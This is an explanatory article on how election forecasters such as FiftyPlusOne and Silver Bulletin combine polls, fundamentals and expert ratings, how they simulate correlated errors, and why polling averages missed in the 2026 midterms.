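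Silver Bulletin uses more local information through a system called CANTOR, which scores how similar each state and district is to every other one in politics, demographics and geography. If Democrats are beating expectations mostly in places that resemble an unpolled district in Iowa, CANTOR raises its estimate for Democrats in that district too. Silver Bulletin gives these estimates only modest weight in its main forecast because they are generally less accurate than local polls or fundamentals.

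Both sites can also work backwards from local polls to estimate the national mood. In early July, FiftyPlusOne found the Democrat within about a point of the Republican in Texas, a state that votes about 12 points more Republican than the country. That result would be expected if Democrats led nationally by about 13 points. The same calculation across 25 races, corrected for the peculiarities of each, gave a national lead of 7.4 points, compared with six on the generic ballot. Silver Bulletin averages the two kinds of estimate.

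Pollsters don't choose races at random. A Republican-leaning state with a strong Democratic challenger attracts polls, while a similar state with a weak challenger may get none. Polled races therefore tend to overstate how well a party does in states that lean toward its opponent. Silver Bulletin corrects for this selection effect.

All of these are estimates of opinion today. To forecast November, FiftyPlusOne adds its usual midterm shift towards the party out of power and, as of late July, allowed for a range of about five points of movement in each race. Silver Bulletin gets its shift from a separate forecast of the national House vote, based on elections since 1946 and on factors such as the president's approval rating. In early August, that forecast had Democrats ahead by about 8.5 points, compared with about seven in the site's estimate of current opinion. The model moves its estimate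 only slightly towards the higher figure, and this adjustment fades by Election Day.

### Fundamentals

The second forecast uses no polls. FiftyPlusOne fits a regression to the congressional elections of the past 20 years with five predictors: partisan lean, incumbency, experience in elected office, fundraising, and how far an incumbent has previously outperformed or underperformed the district's lean. Partisan lean contributes most to the prediction, and experience contributes much less. Having won any earlier office adds about 1.3 points to a candidate's margin in a House race. Senate candidates get an experience score from zero to three, and each step adds about 0.9 points, so a former governor starts about 2.5 points ahead of a newcomer.

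FiftyPlusOne lets the effect of each predictor drift over time, which also makes the forecast less certain. The modellers follow a 2013 study by Lauderdale and Linzer, who argued that regressions with fixed effects make forecasts from fundamentals look more precise than they are.

Silver Bulletin calculates fundamentals in two ways. Its "simple" version is the generic ballot plus the seat's partisan lean. The "fancy" version comes from a large regression that includes candidate experience, voting records in Congress and scandals. Candidates' personal qualities matter less as voters become more partisan, so the simple version now gets almost half the weight in many congressional races. When the two versions disagree, as they do for Vermont's popular Republican governor, whom the simple version would make a near-certain loser, the model puts less weight on both and widens the forecast.

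The two sites also treat new incumbents differently. FiftyPlusOne halves the incumbency credit for first-term members because they have had little time to build a personal following. Silver Bulletin counts a first elected term as an advantage because its regression includes the member's previous margin, and someone who won that margin as a non-incumbent should do better as an incumbent. Each rule is reasonable in its own model but wouldn't make sense in the other.

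Silver Bulletin's model treats a seat with an appointed incumbent, such as Darline Graham's in South Carolina, as open. Graham also entered the race too late to file a fundraising report by the summer. Older versions of the model would have counted her as raising no money, so the modellers changed the code to treat her fundraising as missing data.

Fundamentals are harder to use when there are no comparable past elections. In Spain's 2015 election, two parties with no seats in the previous parliament, Podemos and Ciudadanos, won 69 and 40 of the 350 seats. In *Bayesian forecasting of electoral outcomes with new parties' competition*, Garcia Montalvo, Papaspiliopoulos and Stumpf-Fetizon (2019) replaced the missing election history with large surveys taken before the vote. They estimated how support for each party depended on age, education, province and other traits, and used the census to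 work out how many people of each type lived in each province.

The surveys showed the forecasters where each party's voters were, but weren't reliable enough to set the national totals. So the forecasters simulated many sets of provincial results and weighted each set by how closely its national totals matched the polls, after correcting the polls for house effects. If the uncertainty in the polls follows a bell curve, a simulation two standard deviations away from them gets about 14% of the weight of a perfect match. The national polls therefore set each party's overall level, while the surveys determine how its votes and seats are spread across the country.

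### Turning expert ratings into margins

The Cook Political Report, Sabato's Crystal Ball and Inside Elections each rate every congressional race. FiftyPlusOne gives each rating a number, from +3 for a safe Democratic seat through 0 for a toss-up to −3 for a safe Republican one. It averages the three numbers and converts the average into an expected margin, using a regression on ratings and results since 1998. If two raters say "lean Republican" (−1) and one says "toss-up", the average is −0.67. If one step on the scale had corresponded to six points in past elections, the expected margin would be a Republican lead of four points.

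Raters react slowly in midterms, so FiftyPlusOne shifts the margins of toss-up and leaning seats towards the current national mood, by the amount that would have brought past ratings closer to the results. The shift is largest early in the campaign and falls to zero by Election Day.

Silver Bulletin goes further and removes the raters' view of the national mood. In early August, the race ratings implied that Democrats led nationally by about two points, while the model's own estimate was about seven. Silver Bulletin therefore shifted every rating by the equivalent of five points toward Democrats, so a rating equivalent to a six-point Democratic lead became an 11-point lead. The adjusted ratings keep the raters' opinion of which races are better or worse for each party than the national picture suggests, and this is where their private polls and conversations with campaigns are most useful.

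The safest rating categories carry little information about the margin. Republicans might win a "solid Republican" seat by 15 points or by 50, so Silver Bulletin uses this rating only where, judging by its own forecast, raters could plausibly have chosen a different one.

### Blending the three forecasts

FiftyPlusOne weights the three forecasts by their accuracy in past elections and their uncertainty for the current race. Its procedure is more elaborate than inverse-variance weighting, but the main idea is the same. The numbers here are illustrative.

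| Forecast | Margin | Standard deviation *s* | 1/*s*² | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polls | +4 | 3 | 0.111 | 0.72 |
| Fundamentals | −2 | 6 | 0.028 | 0.18 |
| Ratings | 0 | 8 | 0.016 | 0.10 |

The blended margin is 0.72 × 4 − 0.18 × 2 + 0.10 × 0, or about +2.5.

The polling forecast becomes less certain when there are fewer polls or more time until the election, and the weights change automatically as a result. The next table keeps all three margins the same and varies only the standard deviation of the polling forecast.

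| Standard deviation, polls | Weight on polls | Weight on fundamentals | Weight on ratings | Blended margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.10 | +2.5 |
| 6 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.22 | +0.8 |
| 9 | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.28 | −0.1 |

In the last row, the favourite has changed although no forecast has changed. This is why the full model can rate a race as safe even when one poll shows a tie.

By Election Day, FiftyPlusOne's House forecast typically gives about 50% of the weight to polls, 40% to fundamentals and 10% to ratings. In the simplified formula, these weights would correspond to standard deviations of about 4, 4.5 and 9 points. Polls get only slightly more weight than fundamentals because many House seats have few polls or none. The Senate forecast gives polls more weight than the House forecast does. Four months before the election, fundamentals get the most weight in both chambers.

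The modellers also override the formula in a few situations. They reduce the weight on fundamentals and ratings in Senate races without an incumbent, where both have been less accurate. They give the polls somewhat more weight when a race is heavily polled and its polls differ greatly from the other two forecasts. This improved the model's forecasts of Democratic wins in Republican states in 2012. Such rules are plausible, but the modellers chose them after seeing the results of the elections whose forecasts they improve. FiftyPlusOne acknowledges the problem and says that only future elections can settle it.

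Silver Bulletin gives ratings about one-sixth of the weight in congressional races with polls, down from about a third in earlier versions. It also publishes a forecast without ratings. In recent elections, adding the ratings has typically meant calling only one or two more races correctly out of about 500. Neither figure is much evidence of how well the ratings would do in races where everything else is missing, which is where both models use them most.

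Some forecasters also use prediction-market prices as an input. FiftyPlusOne does not, because traders use its forecasts, so its model would partly be learning from its own output. Expert ratings have a milder version of the same problem, since raters can read the forecasts too.

If the errors of the three illustrative forecasts were independent, the blend would have a standard deviation of 2.5 points, and the candidate with the 2.5-point lead would have an 84% chance of winning. But raters read polls, and an unexpected change in the electorate can mislead all three forecasts. If each pair of errors had a correlation of 0.5, the standard deviation would be 3.4 points and the chance 77%. FiftyPlusOne therefore estimates the blend's uncertainty from the blend's past errors instead of calculating it from the uncertainty of each part.

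### Simulating the errors

FiftyPlusOne ran the whole system on every congressional election from 2006 to 2024, using only information that was available at the time, and recorded the error in every seat each week from about 155 days before the vote. This produced roughly 100,000 errors. A final model divides them into layers:

- a national error that affects every race;
- an error for each chamber;
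- an error for each region;
- an error for each state, in House races;
- an error for each cluster of House districts with similar populations;
- an error for the individual seat, which is larger where polls are scarce or the three forecasts disagree.

Each of the 40,000 simulations draws a new value for every layer of error. For a Senate candidate forecast to win by 2.5 points, one simulation might draw a national error of −1.5, a Senate error of +0.4, a regional error of −0.8 and a seat error of −2.1. The simulated margin is then −1.5, so the candidate loses. The first three errors add up to −1.9, and every other Senate candidate of the same party in that region loses the same 1.9 points in that simulation, before the model adds their own seat errors.

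The layers of error greatly affect the forecast of how many seats a party wins, but they hardly affect its probability of winning a single race, where only the total error counts. Suppose a party leads by two points in each of ten seats, and the total error in each seat has a standard deviation of five points. The party has a 66% chance in every seat, however that error is divided into layers. The table compares independent errors with errors that combine a part shared by all ten seats, with a standard deviation of four points, and a separate part for each seat, with a standard deviation of three.

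| Outcome | Independent errors | Mostly shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Party wins all ten seats | 1.5% | about 28% |
| Party wins two or fewer | 0.4% | about 17% |

A forecaster who assumed that polling errors were independent across races would consider both outcomes very unlikely. In The New Republic's *Transcript* of an October interview, G. Elliott Morris, who built the FiftyPlusOne model, said that people should expect polls to be off by about three points, potentially by about the same amount in every race.

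The standard deviation of each layer is its value on election eve plus an amount proportional to the square root of the number of days left. If it is two points on election eve and three points 100 days earlier, it is 2.5 points with 25 days left. A square root is the natural choice for changes that accumulate independently from day to day, because their variances add.

The small number of elections limits what forecasters can learn from these errors. All the seats in one year share a single national error, so 100,000 seat-level errors contain only about ten national ones. FiftyPlusOne therefore replaces the normal distribution with Student's *t* distribution, which has fatter tails, and sets its degrees of freedom equal to the number of elections, so fewer elections mean fatter tails. With ten elections, an error of more than three times the distribution's scale happens about once in 75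 draws, compared with about once in 370 under a normal distribution with the same scale. Silver Bulletin also uses fat tails but made them thinner in 2026, because more elections had passed without an extreme surprise. Both choices are extrapolations, since ten elections provide almost no direct evidence about events that happen once in 75.

Silver Bulletin's model treats errors in a similar way. It splits the national error into "drift", or future change in opinion, which shrinks to zero by Election Day, and systematic error on the day itself. One random draw applies to all races in a state, including the race for governor. Another set of draws lets a party do better or worse than expected among particular groups, such as Hispanic voters or Catholics, so places with similar voters move together even if they are far apart.

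In both models, the shared polling error can go in either direction and averages zero. The Economist's model instead predicts which party will beat the national polls and by how much, then moves every race accordingly, a "top-down" method that its data editor, Rosenheck, describes in *Off the Charts newsletter*. National polls have tended to exaggerate the lead of whichever party is ahead, with final margins averaging only half of what the polls implied. The method did well in 2022. In 2026 it gave Democrats a 52% chance of winning the Senate, while *FiftyPlusOne first among forecasters in calling 2026 U.S. House election* (Morris, 2026) lists final chances of 79% for FiftyPlusOne and 82% for Silver Bulletin. Those two models were only three points apart even though they handled sponsors, incumbents and ratings differently, so the assumption about shared error probably had a much larger effect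 than those choices, though The Economist's model differed in other ways as well.

How forecasters define the event can matter as much as the error model. In July, FiftyPlusOne simulated an election held that day, and Democrats won the Senate in 50% of the simulations. In that figure, a win by Dan Osborn, an independent in Nebraska who said he would join neither party, counts as a Democratic seat. If his seat isn't counted as Democratic, the figure drops to 41%, with the same polls and the same simulated elections.

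### Estimating daily opinion from all the polls at once

FiftyPlusOne's polling average works in stages: it computes an average, measures each firm's lean against it and then corrects the polls. The main alternative estimates everything together. Jackman (2005), in *Pooling the Polls Over an Election Campaign*, applied it to five series of polls from Australia's 2004 federal election and produced an estimate of support for the governing Coalition on every day of the campaign. True support on each day is a latent variable, which nobody observes directly. Two equations connect it to the polls:

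poll result = support on that day + the firm's lean + noise

support today = support yesterday + a small random change

Together, these equations determine how much a new poll should move the estimate. Suppose the estimate was +2 a week ago with a standard deviation of two points, and opinion typically changes by half a point a day. After seven days without polls, the variance has grown from 4 to 4 + 7 × 0.25 = 5.75. A firm whose polls lean one point in the candidate's favour then publishes a poll showing +7, so the corrected reading is +6. If the poll's noise has a standard deviation of four points, the poll gets a weight of 5.75/(5.75 + 16), or 26%, and the estimate moves from +2 to about +3.1.

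In this model, the discount for old polls follows from how fast opinion moves, so no one has to choose it. A given discount also implies how fast opinion moves. With one poll a day and a noise of 4.5 points per poll, discounting polls by 3% a day is ideal if opinion typically moves by 0.14 points a day, while a 14% discount is ideal if it moves by 0.7 points. Polls become much more frequent in the last two weeks, so a forecaster can discard old ones faster then, even if voters don't become five times as changeable.

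Estimating the leans and daily support together also lets the uncertainty about each affect the estimate of the other. When a firm has published only one poll, an unusual result could come from the firm's lean, noise or a real change in opinion, so the model attributes part of the difference to each. FiftyPlusOne's shrinkage formulas do something similar in separate steps. The two approaches overlap, because the part of FiftyPlusOne's model that covers unpolled seats also treats true opinion in each race as an unknown and each poll as a noisy measurement of it.

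A latent-opinion model can also include fundamentals. Election Day is the last day in the model's series of daily opinion, so a forecast from fundamentals can serve as the prior for that day. Branstetter and colleagues describe how Linzer (2013) combined a historical model with polls to produce state forecasts that changed over the campaign, and how Heidemanns, Gelman and Morris (2020) built on this approach for The Economist's presidential forecast.

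Suppose the forecast from fundamentals is −2 points, with a standard deviation of six points. The polls put current opinion at +4 points, with a standard deviation of two points, and opinion moves by 0.3 points a day.

| Days left | Uncertainty of the polls about Election Day | Weight on fundamentals | Expected margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.6 | 27% | +2.4 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 12% | +3.3 |

The weight on fundamentals falls as the election nears because opinion has less time to change. FiftyPlusOne's weights follow the same pattern, but its modellers set them by comparing how accurate separate forecasts were at each stage of past campaigns. This lets them include expert ratings and other inputs that don't fit easily into an equation for daily opinion. The joint model needs fewer separate rules, but it depends more on its two equations being right. For example, if a scandal moved opinion by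 several points overnight, a model built around small daily changes would need many polls to catch up.

Even the joint model needs an assumption to set the overall level of support, because adding two points to support on every day and subtracting two from every firm's lean gives the same poll results in the first equation. During a campaign, modellers usually assume that the leans average zero across firms. After the election, they can set support on the last day to the actual result and measure each firm's lean against that.

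## Why do polling averages miss even when there are many polls?

A poll of 800 people usually has a stated margin of error of about 3.5 points for one candidate's share of the vote. This covers only sampling error, which arises when a random sample happens to include too many supporters of one side. In a two-way race, the margin of error on the lead is twice as large, because every point one candidate gains is a point the other loses.

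Averaging a few dozen polls removes most of the sampling error. If the average still misses by several points, the polls probably share an error that the stated margin of error doesn't include. Researchers can measure the size of this error after an election by comparing the polls with the vote count.

### Stated and measured error

*Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls* (Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild and colleagues, 2018) compared 4,221 polls completed in the last three weeks of the campaign with the results of 608 state-level races for president, senator and governor between 1998 and 2014. The errors are in the Republican's share of the two-party vote, so doubling them gives the errors in the margin.

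The typical (root-mean-square) error was 3.5 points, about twice what most stated margins of error imply. The gap was much larger for some offices than for others.

| Office | Typical error of a poll | Error expected from sample size | 95% intervals that contained the result | Average size of the bias shared by a race's polls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senator | 3.7 | 2.0 | 73% | 2.1 |
| Governor | 3.9 | 2.1 | 74% | 2.3 |
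| President, by state | 2.5 | 2.0 | 88% | 1.2 |

The last column comes from a model that splits each poll's error into bias and noise. The bias is common to all polls of the race and can change steadily over the three weeks. The noise includes differences between polling firms, and its variance is the sampling variance plus an extra amount for that race. When Shirani-Mehr and colleagues ran the model on simulated random samples with no bias, it estimated a bias of only 0.2 points, so the two points found in real Senate races are not an artefact of the method. They also simulated unbiased polls with twice the normal sampling variance, and the averages of those polls were still much closer to the results than real averages were.

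Over all 608 races, the biases went in both directions and nearly cancelled, but that doesn't help someone forecasting a single race. If the biases in Senate races follow a bell curve around zero, their average size of 2.1 points implies a standard deviation of about 2.6 points, or 5.3 points on the margin. A candidate who led by 2.5 points in the average of an unlimited number of polls would then have a 68% chance of winning.

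Polls share errors because pollsters struggle to reach the same groups and use similar rules to decide who is likely to vote. A surprise in turnout therefore affects all of them at once, as well as polls of other races on the same ballot. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues found correlations of 0.39 to 0.50 between the biases in different races in the same state and year. The average bias showed no consistent trend, even though response rates fell from 36% in 1998 to 9% in 2012.

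Many people have taken from this work the rule that the real margin of error is double the stated one. In the comments under *Survey Statistics* (2026), a blog post about the paper, a reader objected that bias does not usually depend on sample size. Gelman, one of the paper's authors, agreed that doubling was a convenient summary but a poor general rule. It is better to add the variances of the sampling and non-sampling errors. For Senate polls, the figures in the table imply about 3.1 points of non-sampling error. A poll of 800 people then has a typical error of 3.6 points and a poll of 8,000 has 3.2, whereas doubling the sampling error would give the larger poll only 1.1.

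Another commenter described newer work on 6,375 polls of 318 Senate elections from 1990 to 2022, which found that errors had tended to become smaller but more uniform. If that is right, individual polls have become more accurate, but averaging them helps less than it used to.

### Polling error or a late change of mind?

Some of this measured error may come from voters changing their minds after a poll, which the model above allows for only along a straight line. Tierney and Volfovsky (2023), in *Bias and Excess Variance in Election Polling*, replaced the line with a hidden Markov model, in which true opinion takes a small random step each day, as in Jackman's model of the Australian campaign. They fixed the last day at the actual result and worked backwards.

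In this model, an old poll is weaker evidence of bias than a recent one, because opinion had more time to move after it. Suppose a poll's noise has a standard deviation of two points and opinion typically moves by 0.3 points a day. A poll taken 100 days before the election then gives about 31% as much evidence about bias as one taken on election day.

The choice of model can reverse the direction of the estimated bias. In Pennsylvania in 2008, many early polls showed large support for the Republican. As Tierney and Volfovsky included more of these polls, a model with constant opinion implied that the polls had overstated the Republican's support, while the straight-line model implied that they had overstated the Democrat's. The random-walk model's estimate hardly changed. In Florida in 2016, opinion shifted late towards Trump and the last polls were fairly accurate, but the two simpler models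 treated much of the shift as polling bias.

The straight-line model overestimated the size of the bias by about 10% in presidential elections from 2004 to 2020 and by about 25% in Senate elections from 1992 to 2020. Correcting for this would lower the average Senate bias in the table from 2.1 points to roughly 1.7. Tierney and Volfovsky still found that polls overstated the Democrat's share by about two points in both 2016 and 2020.

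Undecided voters can produce a similar error if most of them choose the same candidate. *Polling bias and undecided voter allocations* (2017) attributes a sizeable part of the increase in bias in 2016 to the unusually high number of undecided voters. Distinguishing late movement from polling bias matters mainly after the election, when a forecaster wants to know whether pollsters' methods need correcting.

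### How two million answers can be worth 400

Polls can also miss because willingness to answer is related to voting intention. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived an exact formula for the resulting error:

sample average − population average = *ρ* × √((1 − *f*)/*f*) × *σ*

Here *f* is the fraction of the population that answered, and the middle term measures data quantity. The standard deviation *σ* of the answers across the population measures the problem's difficulty, and is 0.5 for a candidate with about half the vote. Data quality is *ρ*, the correlation across the whole population between answering the survey and supporting the candidate.

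The formula comes from assigning everyone in the population a 1 if they answered and a 0 if they didn't. The error of the sample average equals the covariance between this number and support for the candidate, divided by *f*. A covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations. Here, one is *σ* and the other is √(*f*(1 − *f*)), which gives the middle term when divided by *f*. The formula holds however the sample was obtained, but only if people answer honestly.

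In a random sample, *ρ* differs from zero only by chance, typically by about 1/√*N*, where *N* is the population size. It therefore shrinks as the population grows, which is why a random sample of 1,000 works about as well for a country as for a town. When people choose whether to answer, *ρ* can stay the same however large the population is, and the error then becomes many times larger than the stated margin.

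For the 2016 presidential election, Meng guessed that all the late polls together might have reached 1% of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people. If the country was evenly split, and 0.95% of Trump supporters answered compared with 1.05% of everyone else, Trump's share of the combined sample would be 47.5%, which is 2.5 points too low, and *ρ* would be about −0.005. A random sample of 400 people has the same typical error, so the 2.3 million answers would carry as much information as those 400. A margin of error calculated from the full sample would be less than a tenth of a point, while the appropriate one is about five points.

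The pooled sample is hypothetical, but Meng estimated the correlation *ρ* from the 2016 Cooperative Congressional Election Study, an online survey with 64,600 respondents. He kept the 35,829 whom researchers could match to records showing that they had voted, and compared their answers with the result in each state. For Trump supporters *ρ* was negative in almost every state and averaged about −0.005, while for Clinton supporters it centred on zero. He used unweighted answers, and most pollsters would have removed some of the bias by weighting. The example is also sensitive to the response gap. If the gap were ten times smaller, the 2.3 million answers would be worth 40,000 random ones, which is still a 98% loss in effective sample size.

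Vaccination surveys offer another test because health authorities counted the doses. *Causal Modeling to Mitigate Selection Bias and Unmeasured Confounding* cites a comparison of US surveys up to May 2021. The Delphi-Facebook survey overestimated vaccine uptake by 17 points and the Census Household Pulse survey by 14. A much smaller Axios-Ipsos survey with a different design overestimated it by only five. A random sample of nine people would typically miss by as much as the Delphi-Facebook survey did, and a random sample of 100 by as much as the Axios-Ipsos survey.

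Surveys of vaccine uptake in India had the same problem in 2021. According to *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data*, a survey with a median of 25,000 respondents overestimated uptake by 37 points on average, while one with 2,700 respondents was off by 14. Election polls rarely miss by this much, partly because pollsters can weight their samples by party or past vote, which are closely related to vote choice.

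### What happened in 2026

The 2026 midterms produced a clear case of shared error. The misses averaged four points, as mentioned earlier, but varied widely. Pew Research Center found that polls understated the Democratic margin by eight to nine points in the races for senator and governor in Texas and Georgia, and in North Carolina's Senate race. The miss was under one point in both Kansas races. Polls overstated the Democratic margin in only one of the 27 races, for governor of Pennsylvania, by 2.2 points. The misses had a standard deviation of three points.

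Pew Research Center's 27 misses averaged 4.4 points of margin, ignoring direction, which is ordinary for single races. Doubling the shared biases measured between 1998 and 2014 gives about 4.2 points in Senate races and 4.6 in races for governor. But 26 of the 27 misses went the same way, so they didn't cancel when forecasters added up seats.

*The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did* (Morris, 2026) covers a broader set of contests that includes House districts. On average, Democrats did 3.5 points better than polls from the last three weeks had indicated. Since 1998, polls have usually missed by about 2.8 points in one direction or the other, and only 2020, 1998 and 2016 had larger misses. The average miss was 3.2 to 3.3 points for each of the three offices, but about five points for the generic ballot.

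Extra interviews helped little in the Texas Senate race. Stevenson (2026), in *Best and worst pollsters in GOP midterms bloodbath*, compared the final polls of five firms in six toss-up Senate races, including Texas. New York Times/Siena had the Democrat, James Talarico, ahead by 7.1 points, AtlasIntel by 5.9 and YouGov by 4. Talarico won by 12.1 points, so the average of the three polls missed his margin by 6.4 points. The polls had 5,034 respondents between them, and if these had been one random sample, the sampling error of the lead would have been about 1.4 points.

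In Ohio the average of the same firms' polls was much more accurate. It was almost exact because their errors nearly cancelled: AtlasIntel's poll was 2.5 points too favourable to the Democrat, and YouGov's was three points too unfavourable.

### Turnout or non-response?

One explanation is differential non-response, meaning that people who were going to vote Democratic were less likely to answer surveys than otherwise similar people. The competing explanation is that the pollsters reached a representative sample but wrongly predicted which respondents would vote.

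Morris argues that turnout explains most of the miss. His poll weights all adults so that the votes they say they cast in 2024 match Trump's 1.5-point win. Respondents who said they would definitely vote in 2026 reported voting for Kamala Harris over Trump by 5.2 points in 2024. The Voter Poll, a survey of the 2026 electorate, found almost the same figure among people who voted. The "definite" voters in Morris's September and October polls favoured Democrats by 15.2 points, close to the projected margin of 14. But his final published poll had Democrats ahead by only 12, and the average of other generic-ballot polls was about nine.

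The next table compares how definite voters in Morris's last poll planned to vote for the House with what The Voter Poll found.

| Vote in 2024 | Morris's poll, Democrat–Republican | The Voter Poll, Democrat–Republican |
|---|---|---|
| Trump | 9%–89% | 7%–91% |
| Harris | 97%–2% | 97%–2% |
| Did not vote | 70%–22% | 71%–25% |

If Trump voters who had switched sides were refusing surveys, Morris's poll should have contained too few of them, but it contained slightly more than The Voter Poll did. This is good evidence about one poll, though The Voter Poll is also a survey and could be missing some of the same people. Morris also chose the group of definite voters after the result was known. When there are several possible definitions of a likely voter, one will often match the result by chance.

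The turnout explanation is consistent with Pew Research Center's observation that Democratic supporters were more enthusiastic and more willing to take surveys. Pollsters normally give Democrats less weight when a sample contains too many of them. If those Democrats responded because they were unusually keen to vote, the weighting removes information about turnout along with the bias.

In the Voter Poll's figures, Democrats win people who voted in 2024 by about four points if Trump voters outnumber Harris voters by 1.5 points, as they did in that election, and by ten if Harris voters are five points ahead. In the second case, a pollster who forces likely voters to match the 2024 result would understate the Democrats' lead by almost six points. Weighting all adults to the 2024 result, as Morris does, avoids this error because the pollster can still let turnout differ between Trump and Harris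 voters.

Official records of who voted will allow a better test. They don't show how anyone voted, but pollsters can match them to their own respondents, as was done in Meng's data for 2016. If the respondents who actually voted had told pollsters they favoured Democrats by about 14 points, the samples were sound and the turnout models were wrong. If they had favoured Democrats by only nine, either the samples lacked Democratic voters or people changed their minds late. Panel surveys, which interview the same people before and after the election, can distinguish between these two explanations. Pew Research Center said in mid-November that it was far too early to identify the cause, because compiling these data takes time. Stevenson's November 24 ranking measures the firms' errors but doesn't explain what caused them.

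### Can a forecaster correct for last time's bias?

Shifting the 2026 generic ballot toward Republicans to correct for past polling errors would have increased the miss from 5 points to 7.5. Polls had underestimated Trump in 2016, 2020 and 2024, so a forecaster could reasonably have expected them to underestimate Republicans again and made this correction in advance. The national miss in 2024 was about 2.5 points, according to Silver Bulletin's *Polling is becoming more of an art than a science* (2025), and a shift of that size would have cut the Democrats' 2026 lead from about 9 points to 6.5.

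Three misses in the same direction are weak evidence of a lasting bias, because if each direction is equally likely every time, three in a row will match in one case out of four. Any correction also depends on which past elections the forecaster compares with. Silver Bulletin noted that polls in the 2018 and 2022 midterms had little overall bias, so a forecaster who compared 2026 only with other midterms would have made no correction. That would have been better than correcting for the three earlier misses, but it would still have left the whole five-point miss. The Economist's model used the pattern that national polls exaggerate the lead of whichever party is ahead, which also failed in 2026, when the polls understated the lead.

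Pollsters also change their methods after a miss, so the next polls may not have the bias that the last election revealed. In 2016 most polls included too many college graduates, who leaned Democratic. Far more pollsters weighted by education afterwards, but the 2020 miss was even larger. Many then turned to weighting by party or past vote. In *Polls missed bigger on the midterms than in 2016*, published by Axios the day after the midterms, Rothschild (2026) cited an estimate that nearly 70% of national polls used such weighting in 2024, and asked whether corrections for past misses had contributed to the new one.

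Even the value of a single correction can change from one election to the next. Nate Cohn, who runs the New York Times/Siena poll, told Silver Bulletin that weighting by recalled vote would have made polls less accurate in every earlier presidential election since 2004, but it appears to have helped in most states in 2024. In the same article, almost two years before the midterms, AtlasIntel's chief executive, Andrei Roman, warned that this weighting makes sense when turnout is similar in both parties and may help less when one side is more engaged.

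The errors in German vaccination surveys changed direction even faster. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* compares 34 surveys of adults under 60 with a benchmark. Of the eight that began between February and June 2021, seven underestimated the vaccination rate, and their median error was 2.6 points. Most of the surveys whose error was statistically significant overestimated the rate, and the median error across all 34 was 9.8 points. A correction learned from the early surveys would have made most of the later estimates less accurate.

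A past bias is worth correcting when there is reason to think its cause will persist and there are many cases in which to measure it. The bias in polls paid for by campaigns meets both conditions, because campaigns always have a motive to publish good news and each election provides many such polls. There is less reason to expect the overall polling error of an election year to repeat, and there are few past cases in which to measure it. Past years are still useful for estimating how large that error may be, even if they are little help in predicting its direction.

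An individual firm's record can also mislead, though it is a more promising guide. Stevenson reports that VoteHub, a site that grades pollsters partly on their errors, gives New York Times/Siena and InsiderAdvantage an A and AtlasIntel, YouGov and Emerson a B. In the six toss-up races, New York Times/Siena was the most accurate, with an average error of 2.1 points, but InsiderAdvantage came fourth with 4.9, behind AtlasIntel and YouGov.

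### Why the polls can't reveal an error they all share

As the South Carolina example showed, a forecaster can't separate public opinion from an error the polls share using the current polls alone, however many there are. Separating them requires other information or an assumption.

Suppose a candidate leads by four points in an average of so many polls that noise is negligible. The forecast based on fundamentals is a tie, with a standard deviation of four points, and the forecaster assumes that the error shared by all the polls has a standard deviation of three points. The combined forecast then depends on the mean assumed for that error.

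| Assumed average of the shared error | Expected margin | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +2.6 | 86% |
| 2 points in the candidate's favour | +1.3 | 70% |

Both rows are consistent with all the polls, and another hundred polls showing the same lead would not change either one. The fundamentals provide some information, since a large gap between them and the polls makes a polling error more likely, but they could also be wrong.

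In *Efficient scenario analysis in real-time Bayesian election forecasting via sequential meta-posterior sampling*, Han, Gelman and Vehtari (2026) ran this kind of test on the presidential model that Gelman had helped build for The Economist, using the polls available 14 days before the 2016 election. The model normally assumes that errors shared across states average zero. Han and colleagues moved that average by three-quarters of its assumed standard deviation in each direction. In an evenly divided state, that shift is about one point of vote share, or two points of margin.

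When Han and colleagues assumed that the polls were biased towards Democrats, the Democratic forecasts for Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin all fell, and a substantial number of electoral votes switched parties. They concluded that a forecast such as an 80% chance of a Democratic victory can depend heavily on the assumption that the average error is zero, which can't be checked from the polls. The bias they assumed was smaller than some past errors. Tierney and Volfovsky put the 2016 bias at about two points of vote share.

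The forecasts moved by different amounts, even though the assumed error was the same in every state. They moved less in states where the fundamentals favoured Democrats. Han and colleagues regard this as undesirable, because the model used its assumptions about each state to distribute an error it had no information about.

### Herding

Close agreement between polls can make a shared error look unlikely. Some of that agreement may come from herding, in which pollsters withhold unusual results or adjust their likely-voter models until their numbers resemble everyone else's. Roman told Silver Bulletin that it is easier for a firm to be wrong along with the whole industry than alone. Herding makes an average look more certain than it is, because each new poll partly repeats the earlier ones.

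A narrow spread doesn't prove herding, because weighting by past vote also makes polls more alike. Past vote predicts current vote very well. If 97% of Harris voters and 7% of Trump voters support Democrats, and the sample contains the right number of each, the only sampling error left is in how many people who switched sides the poll happens to include. For a poll of 800 people who all voted in 2024 and remember correctly how, the sampling error of the Democrats' share falls from 1.8 points to about 0.8. Even without herding, polls would then cluster much more tightly than their stated margins of error suggest, and if the weighting target were wrong, they would cluster around the wrong number.

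Pollsters also have incentives to publish outliers. Patrick Ruffini, a Republican pollster, told Silver Bulletin that outliers attract headlines and occasionally make a firm look brilliant. AtlasIntel's last national poll of 2026 had Democrats ahead by 14.1 points when the Silver Bulletin average was 8.9. The party was on course to win by about 14, so if AtlasIntel had moved its figure towards the average, forecasters would have lost one of the most accurate readings of the campaign.

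## How can data collected for another purpose be used in a forecast?

Many forecasts have to rely on data collected for another purpose, such as web searches, factory orders or a trial on a different group of patients. A forecaster can calibrate a single proxy against past outcomes, infer an unobserved (latent) variable from many data series, or use expert judgement to adjust each study for its likely errors. Calibration needs the most past outcomes, while expert adjustment can work with none, which matters a great deal for one-off events.

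### Calibrating a proxy against past outcomes

The simplest method is a regression on past cases in which both the proxy and the outcome are known:

outcome = *a* + *b* × proxy + error

The forecaster estimates *a* and *b* from those cases and then enters the current value of the proxy. FiftyPlusOne converts race ratings into margins this way.

The fitted slope already allows for noise in the proxy. If half of the proxy's variance is noise, the slope is half of what it would be for a perfect measurement, which pulls forecasts based on extreme readings towards the average. This adjustment is right if new readings are as noisy as the old ones, but too strong if the instrument has since improved.

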